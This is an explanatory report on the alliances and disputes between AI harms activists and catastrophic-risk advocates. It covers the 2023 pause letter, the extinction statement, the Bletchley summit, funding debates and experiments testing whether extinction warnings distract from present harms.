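# Coalitions and conflicts between AI harms activists and catastrophic risk advocates

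## The groups and what each wants

AI harms activists and catastrophic risk advocates both want governments to restrain the companies that build artificial intelligence. AI harms activists campaign against the damage AI does now to jobs and pay, to artists, to people whom automated systems misjudge, and to towns that share water and electricity with data centers. Catastrophic risk advocates campaign on the risk that far more capable systems could escape human control, help someone kill large numbers of people, or cause human extinction. Since 2023 the two groups have sometimes signed the same letters and backed the same bills, but they have also attacked each other in public.

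Harms activists draw on research in AI ethics, and catastrophic risk advocates draw on research in AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places most of his own work in AI safety, calls the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis. AI safety deals with systems able to rival humanity for control, while AI ethics deals with biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Many writers call these concerns "long-term" and "near-term", but Häggström would drop those terms because many experts now expect the decisive breakthrough in AI within years.

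The underlying disagreement is about how likely people are to build AI agents that nobody can control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that safety researchers generally expect this to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values. Safety work tends to count everyone equally, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both communities want stronger regulation and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, but they still had a bitter quarrel over priorities in 2023. Bristow and colleagues warn that many people fit neither camp.

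### The organisations

Four groups recur on the catastrophic risk side. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI labs to pause their most advanced work. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, organises street protests and wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Encode is unusual among the four because it came to catastrophic risk from another issue. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores.

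The AI Now Institute, a New York research and policy group funded by foundation grants, does much of the coalition-building on the AI harms side. In July 2025 it and more than 90 other organisations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the Trump administration's industry-friendly plan. AI Now argued that teachers, workers, health care providers and parents should decide where AI is used and be free to rule out some uses altogether. The coalition's members ranged from the Algorithmic Justice League to Mothers Against Media Addiction, but included none of the four catastrophic risk groups.

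Unions, environmental groups and anti-monopoly groups came to AI with members, budgets and opponents they already had, and they can work with either side.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represented nearly 15 million workers when it published its demands in October 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation asks for bargaining over new technology, human review of automated decisions on hiring, pay and firing, a right of appeal for workers, and serious financial penalties for companies whose systems do harm. In the press release for the launch, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, used the language of catastrophic risk advocates, calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". She also promised to fight companies whose systems harm workers without accountability.

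National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, wants stricter limits on AI than most unions do. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces its stance to the electronic record systems that Kaiser Permanente hospitals introduced in 2004, which began to make staffing and discharge decisions that nurses and other staff would otherwise have made. The union does not rule out that AI could help its members, but it wants regulators to test and approve new technology before hospitals may use it. In a flyer on patients' rights, it puts the burden of proving safety on developers and deployers. It also supports a stop on new data centers, which leaders at the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention rejected, partly to protect construction jobs (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

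SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, has narrower aims. Its 2023 strike won a rule that studios must get informed consent and pay fairly for digital replicas of performers. According to Fortune (2026), its negotiators then sought a "Tilly tax", a fee that would make an artificial performer cost as much as a real one, named after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood. The union also wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people ownership of their own voice and likeness. A group with one precise demand can have unexpected allies. TheWrap reported that the union strongly supported the section on digital replicas in the White House's AI framework, while the AFL-CIO attacked the framework for its limits on state law.

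Members fund the unions through dues. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA charged $241.32 a year plus 1.575 percent of covered earnings up to $1 million, so a performer with $60,000 in covered earnings owed about $1,186.

The environmental group to know is Food & Water Watch, which in December 2025 organised a letter from more than 230 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asking Congress to stop new data centers nationwide. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) lists the reasons as energy demand, fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. Impala's *Food & Water Watch* shows that the group had revenue of $20.7 million in 2025, with 94 percent from contributions and none from government grants.

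Anti-monopoly groups such as the American Economic Liberties Project and the Open Markets Institute, both members of the July 2025 coalition, object to the size and political power of a few firms, so they ask whether only the largest firms could afford to comply with any AI rule. Public Citizen, the consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971 and that refuses corporate and government money, shares much of that outlook. The environmental group Food and Water Watch belongs to the same long-standing network. It grew out of Public Citizen with $12,593 in seed money, according to *Food and Water Watch*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. Staff of Public Citizen and Food and Water Watch helped with the federal recommendations in AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, a guide to fighting data center expansion.

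### Why the donors became an issue

Much of the early money for AI safety came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has given over $4 billion on the couple's behalf, to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing, and that it "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the beneficiaries.

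Effective altruists try to work out where a dollar does the most good. Coefficient Giving compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money would achieve. Preventing human extinction scores very high on this test even if extinction is unlikely, because extinction would affect everyone and few funders have worked on preventing it. A tenant-screening program that turns away Black applicants scores lower, because it affects fewer people and civil rights groups already work on the problem. So donors who use this method tend not to fund the causes of AI harms activists, whatever they think of those causes.

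The imbalance caused resentment. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that safety groups recruit students more effectively, place sympathetic people in influential positions, and handle conflicts of interest badly when their people advise politicians. In October 2023, Politico gave an example of the last complaint, reporting that Open Philanthropy money was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that new rules would govern. Some people on the safety side dispute that the imbalance exists.

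The description "funded by effective altruists" fits some campaign groups better than others. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute received its first large grant from Elon Musk, and most of its wealth comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated in 2021. A donor's identity matters for trust, though it doesn't show whether a group's demands are sound. Union officers answer to dues-paying members, and when a grant-funded group asks them to sign something, they reasonably want to know whom that group answers to.

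### The policy tools

A training pause halts the training of AI systems above some level of ability or computing power. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model.

That phrase is hard to enforce, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A compute threshold avoids the problem by applying a rule only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Several American proposals set the threshold at 10^26. A developer with 20,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach it in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The count is only a proxy for danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

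A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it trains or releases a system, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a medicine. The nurses are in effect demanding licences when they call for testing and approval before use, but for hospital software rather than superintelligence (AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work).

A published safety framework requires less of a company. The company publishes which catastrophic dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test goes badly. A law can require the company to publish the framework and follow it, but the company doesn't need anyone's consent to proceed.

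A data center moratorium is a temporary stop on approving or building large data centers. Supporters usually want it to last until a condition is met, not until a set date. National Nurses United's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders that would keep the moratorium in place until national safeguards protect workers, electricity prices and the environment and ensure that AI is safe, including for "the future of humanity". The union also calls this a pause on AI development, reasoning that the industry cannot grow without data centers.

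Preemption is a federal rule that cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress can also set minimum standards and let states exceed them, which campaigners call a floor instead of a ceiling.

In 2025, the word "moratorium" usually meant a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering, which people on all sides called the AI moratorium. AI companies wanted it, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Friends of the Earth belonged to the coalition that celebrated that defeat in July 2025. Its position was consistent when it signed the letter in December asking for a different moratorium, on data centers.

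### Agreement without shared reasons

Groups that disagree about the danger can still want the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of such agreements, which he called "incompletely theorized agreements". Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observed that people often accept a principle but disagree about cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but divide over abortion. He was more interested in the reverse, where people agree on an outcome and a modest rule that explains it while disagreeing about the deeper theory. Three people can vote for the same statute protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another for the stability of ecosystems, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds a working method, moving to something more particular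 whenever an abstraction divides people.

An invented example shows how this works for AI and where it fails. A state bill would require every data center above 100 megawatts to report its electricity use and number of AI chips each month. A ratepayers' association supports it to get evidence for its case against higher electricity bills. A group that fears loss of human control supports it because the chip counts would show who can train the most powerful models. Both testify, and the bill advances. Then a company asks for an exemption for sites that generate their own power. The ratepayers can accept this because such sites add little to their bills, but it would make the bill useless to the other group, since a model trained off the grid is just as dangerous. Until the amendment, the two groups had not needed to discuss their reasons with each other.

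Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy researchers, applied Sunstein's idea to AI in 2021. They recommended it for urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. They thought researchers worried about present harms and those worried about later ones could jointly support limits on military AI, measures against AI-made disinformation, and caution in publishing research that others might misuse. As evidence, they cited scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to concrete shared goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. They also cited a public feud among nanotechnology researchers in 2003, which may have reduced that field's influence. These cases are only suggestive, and they involve experts. Signing a joint paper doesn't put a scholar's wages at stake, as an agreement could for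 a union whose members build data centers.

Stix and Maas also described how such agreements can fail. The parties may not discover the limits of their agreement until a new question comes up. Agreeing early can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing any policy. Sunstein's judges also have to decide the case in front of them, a pressure campaign groups don't face because they can leave.

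In a spring 2026 letter to Congress, more than 40 organizations asked for a federal law that protects workers and leaves states free to do more (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Their arguments concern discrimination, surveillance, privacy and lost livelihoods, and they do not mention extinction. The AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Encode signed, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

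## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of distraction

The disagreement over priorities became a public quarrel in the last week of March 2023, when news spread of the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute wanted every major lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months and to let outsiders verify the halt. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

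The letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. Governments would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, promote watermarks for synthetic media, build an auditing system, establish liability for harm from AI, fund safety research and prepare institutions for economic and political disruption. Much of that list would have suited AI harms activists. Two of the letter's four rhetorical questions concerned propaganda and lost jobs, and the other two concerned nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control over civilisation.

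The institute's staff wrote the text with advice from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and from the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures by 29 March, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The Decoder found three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind on the list and nobody from OpenAI. It also found Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Someone had leaked the letter early, and malicious users added the names of people who had never signed. The institute tightened its checks, and the count eventually reached 31,810.

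### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that language models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. The institute cited the paper to support a sentence about the risks of AI "with human-competitive intelligence". They objected to the citation because, while they agreed that such systems do harm, they denied that the systems are intelligent.

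Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, criticized the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4 and that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

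Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered at more length on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They endorsed some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide the future of AI. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

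Gebru and colleagues named three harms that they thought the Future of Life Institute had ignored: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to build products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and power is concentrated in a few hands, which worsens inequality. They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They called it a "dangerous ideology" and linked the institute to visions of space colonies and trillions of digital people.

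Their argument about language matters more for later alliances. They wrote that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too readily. They argued that it also moves responsibility away from the builders, because a mind that nobody can control sounds like something that happened to a company. They applied the same reasoning to the institute's wish to give society time to "adapt". They saw the race to build larger systems as a series of choices that firms made for profit and that regulators could change.

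They also disputed who should have a say. They argued that academics enjoying an "AI summer" depend heavily on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted to hear from immigrants facing digital border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling with bills. They asked for rules requiring builders to disclose training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do. They also pointed to another footnote, in which the institute had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects. Gebru and colleagues objected to the word "potentially" because they saw eugenics as a real and continuing harm.

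Gebru and colleagues went too far when they replied that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the institute had asked for liability and watermarks and had raised concerns about propaganda and automation. Their criticism is stronger on data theft and the treatment of workers, which the institute did not mention.

The institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, and damage to labour and the environment "deeply concerning", and cited its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. It responded to criticism about hype by admitting that it might be wrong about how soon very capable systems would arrive. It answered Mitchell's question about what counts as more powerful by saying that a pause could apply above a compute threshold.

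### The extinction statement and the UK summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no policy. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

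In March the critics had accused an advocacy group of having the wrong priorities. With those executives among the signatories, by June they could also ask what companies gained by warning the public about their own products. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker said such talk distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the climate harm caused by computing. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also argued that regulators were being distracted. AI executives had met President Biden that summer and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless and aimed at theoretical apocalypses. A June editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking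 about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute it.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had tried to preempt this criticism in the press release by naming malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that governments had to deal with alongside extinction.

Other critics took the danger of extinction more seriously but disagreed about its priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, accepted that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely. But it argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier, so the world should prepare for rogue humans first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* added that flawed systems, for instance in automated nuclear strike technology,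 are more likely to cause mass deaths than superintelligent ones. If so, work on present problems would also reduce the later danger.

In the autumn the dispute extended to a government summit. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited governments and companies to discuss AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. Britain's TUC, a federation of 48 unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights campaigns, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the AFL-CIO signed it.

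The signatories objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They gave examples of present harms, such as people being fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode. Unlike the March reply, the letter did not dismiss future risks. The signatories wrote that tackling these harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". They cared more about being included in the discussions than about promoting a different theory of AI.

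Sunak defended the summit in Computer Weekly, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction yet, but that the consequences would be serious enough to merit a summit. His organisers also reasoned that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and job losses. Of the four roundtables on risk, three dealt with catastrophic dangers and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. This is the clearest case from 2023 of catastrophic risks taking up space that AI harms activists wanted for their own concerns. It supports a narrower criticism than the critics made, since a summit of governments is poorly suited to settling issues such as how landlords screen tenants.

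The split was only partial that autumn. On 25 October the institute and Encode, then called Encode Justice, had published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which asked for three US policies to address present harms and emerging threats together.

Nobody adopted the pause. Research went on, and current systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The institute had mainly hoped that the competing companies would stop and coordinate on safety. It had also said that the letter could help build political will, and it could point to early responses. The Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked American regulators to stop new GPT releases, and a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own letter, though they doubted the warnings of extinction. In October 2025 the institute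 called for a much stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### What the distraction charge claims

Critics who call the extinction warnings a distraction have made at least four claims: that the warnings make the public worry less about present harms, lead regulators to write the wrong rules, pull money away from groups that fight those harms, and take up newspaper space that would otherwise go to covering them. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

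The argument behind all four is that attention and money are finite. Häggström points out that this doesn't settle the matter, because the total may change. For example, a hypothetical newspaper runs 40 articles on AI a month, 10 about extinction and 30 about present harms. After an open letter, the extinction articles rise to 25. If the editor keeps the total at 40, articles on present harms fall to 15. If the letter increases readers' interest in AI generally and the total rises to 60, they grow to 35. Present harms lose coverage only when the total grows by less than the number of extinction articles does. Reasoning alone can't establish which case applies.

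Some of the people who make the charge have interests of their own. In a philosophical analysis of arguments against talk of extinction, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) list Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, among those who call it a distraction. Companies can benefit from warnings about extinction, as Baker argued, but also when people stop listening to those warnings.

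### What the experiments found

The largest test of the claim about public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

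Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

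If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the estimated differences, with P values in the last column. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as significant.

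| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
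| Impact of immediate harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. Most estimates of their effect on concern about immediate harms are slightly positive, whereas the distraction charge predicts a fall. The exception is the May result on impact, where readers of extinction headlines rated present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. Judging from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points.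 Extinction headlines may therefore make present harms seem slightly less serious, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with these data. Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They expected the two kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they occurred.

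Häggström also cites a much smaller 2023 experiment by Friedrich, with 82 respondents. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). People who answered questions on safety first did not care less about bias afterwards, and they supported policies against bias somewhat more. The reverse order had no such effect. If the respondents were split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, several times what a few survey questions normally produce. Its lack of a distraction effect is therefore only weak evidence against one, though it is consistent with the Zurich results.

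Both experiments measured what people say minutes after reading or answering something, so neither can show the effects of months of news coverage. More importantly, participants can give every risk a ten, while a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a limited number of grants. The experiments also cannot detect an editor dropping a story about tenant screening to make room for one about extinction, because the experimenters chose what everyone read. The results are relevant to the claim about public opinion but provide almost no evidence on the claims about laws, money and newspapers.

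*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested different ways of presenting AI risk on 1,063 respondents, makes the worry about public opinion look weaker still. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. If these results hold, extinction warnings are unlikely to crowd present harms out of voters' minds. The finding also gives catastrophic risk advocates a practical reason to campaign on jobs and children, which AI harms activists may welcome or may see as borrowing their issues.

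### Laws and money

The evidence for the remaining claims is thinner and comes from one side. Häggström relies on a late-2023 review by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to AI safety. Grunewald examined what happened to present-harm causes after the wave of extinction coverage that spring. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and content disclosure.

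Funders also kept supporting AI harms groups after the letter. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

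Online search data was more mixed. Searches for most of the critics and their organisations held steady or grew, but a simple statistical model linked extra interest in existential risk to slightly fewer searches for copyright and for AI ethics as a topic.

These figures can't show what would have happened without the open letters. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and money and attention were flowing to everything connected with AI. Present-harm groups might have received still more if extinction had stayed out of the news. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may reflect choices made before the letters. Häggström, who admits to being a partisan too, considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks it is premature to assert the charge with certainty, which seems fair. The summit remains the best evidence for the charge, because its organisers had limited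 places on the agenda and explained why they gave most of them to catastrophic risks.

Häggström expected to find each field telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely complained about the ethicists' work, though they did complain that ethicists dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without an argument. Some also gave present harms lower priority, as Hinton did when he called the prospect of AI replacing humans a more serious threat than discrimination.

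### How far apart the research fields are

Two studies have counted papers to measure how separate the two fields are. They show whether the people who would have to cooperate already work together, but they do not test the distraction charge directly, since a researcher who never co-writes papers with the other side might still share its funding or lose funding to it.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model removed irrelevant matches, 6,442 papers remained. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and classed it as pure safety if all of them did, pure ethics if none did, and mixed otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed, compared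 with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. About 83 percent of the links joined people in the same category. The two fields were also less connected than they would be by chance. Within five steps through co-authors, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when they kept the network but shuffled the labels at random.

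The study claims that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Almost any two groups in this network would be connected through the same prolific authors, so most of this dependence is typical of academic publishing in general.

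The network also leaves out researchers with a single paper. Although the papers divide sharply between the two fields, 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Keywords are a crude way to classify either papers or researchers, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much safety research first appears.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, rather than who writes with whom. Their ethics collection holds all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and a number of individuals. They used software to find clusters of related terms, and used these to develop lists of risks and remedies. One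 of the two researchers then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and gave each paper up to three labels.

Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and safety papers with badly specified systems, a category that includes poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Extinction, the subject of the public quarrel, was a small part of the literature. Algorithmic management at work and the lack of appeal against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, and self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents almost entirely in safety papers.

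AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their outputs, that companies inflate benchmark results, that training data are opaque and that governance is inadequate, but their reasons differ. Ethics researchers want to trace data so that they can hold someone accountable, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised or can do.

The abstracts have grown more alike over the years, with safety papers moving towards the typical ethics paper more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest this may simply be because researchers now use the same AI tools to polish their prose. Their sampling also created some of the difference they found, because they identified ethics papers by two conferences and safety papers largely by a list of labs.

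Neither study covers unions, environmental groups or street campaigns. A nurse can testify for a bill without having co-authored research with anyone in the other field. But the separation between the two fields still matters to lawmakers and campaigners, because they get much of their expert advice from researchers in those fields.

### Four ways of dealing with the split

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways in which the fields deal with each other.

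In radical confrontation, people try mainly to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions when it is based on careful scholarship, but otherwise it puts off newcomers and crowds out mixed views. The 2023 reply to the pause letter had some of both. It made a serious argument that talk of digital minds excuses the people building AI, and that argument would hold without the sentence about space colonies and digital people.

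Disengagement means refusing to discuss the tension, often by telling everyone to get on with the technical work. This avoids conflict but leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the idea that everyone in AI safety is a longtermist or that AI ethics is only about fairness scores.

In compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share a conference or a coalition, and each states its priorities without asking how they fit with the other's. Hendrycks's sentence about immediate risks reads like an example, because he acknowledged present harms in a press release for a statement that did not mention them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this kind of coexistence can turn into using the other side's concerns as cover. An advocate who takes up children's safety only because it tests well runs the same risk.

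Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, concentrating on shared research problems and leaving shared communities and philosophies to others. In this approach, the two sides spell out their disagreements, including those that cannot be settled, and look for joint work on particular problems.

Sunstein would have people set aside their deepest disagreements, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want them to address the friction directly. Which approach suits campaigners depends on how long their alliance must last. Two groups that want one bill passed this session can work together without discussing their reasons. If the bill then goes through two years of amendments, they should know in advance which amendments each could accept.

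### Is the division a false binary?

Bristow and colleagues go further and argue that the two camps are stereotypes. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether powerful models that anyone can download are dangerous, whether anyone can steer the course of technology, and whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction. Someone's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. Marcus, for example, signed the pause letter despite his doubts about language models. Bristow and colleagues fear that if everyone sorts into two teams, the conflict will harden as it has over climate change and COVID-19, and partisan politics will take over the debate and deadlock regulation.

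They want more people to act as what they call "surprising validators", who publicly admit when the other side is right. An ethicist might concede that recent advances are not all snake oil, and a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss discrimination. They also ask both sides to test disputed claims, and Hoes and Gilardi have since tested one.

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars reject this kind of bridge-building. Their objection rests on more than hostility. People may hold a range of views, but an agenda with four roundtables still forces a choice about which topics to discuss. The main disagreement is also substantive, since Bristow and colleagues themselves trace much of the dispute to how likely uncontrollable AI is.

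People who put the chance of AI causing human extinction near zero will look instead at the present effects of the warnings. Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, favours rules that only large firms can afford, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Critics call such talk "criti-hype", a term also used in the later dispute over banning superintelligence. On this view, asking critics to compromise means asking them to help advertise the product. Bender expressed a suspicion of class interest in 2023, writing that elites were "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

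The strength of the objection depends on how well it estimates the danger. Häggström argues the opposite from three premises: that a machine could far surpass people at the skills needed to take power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such a machine may develop goals of its own unless its makers succeed in preventing it. If the premises are right, asking people to stop warning about extinction is reckless. If they are wrong, as the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker thinks when she calls the danger a "ghost story", there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere. Häggström complains that ethicists rarely say which premise they reject. Surveys of public opinion and counts of co-authors can't settle whether the premises are true, and people who disagree about them will keep disagreeing about distraction.

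The objection is also weaker against some kinds of cooperation than others. A union can support liability for AI developers without affirming that AI might kill everyone. The objection is stronger when the shared text mentions extinction, or when the union signs a statement alongside an AI company's chief executive.

Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers will not cooperate with safety advocates until those advocates admit that talk of extinction, true or not, benefits AI companies and so helps enable the harms those companies cause. Safety advocates could admit this without lowering their estimate of the danger.

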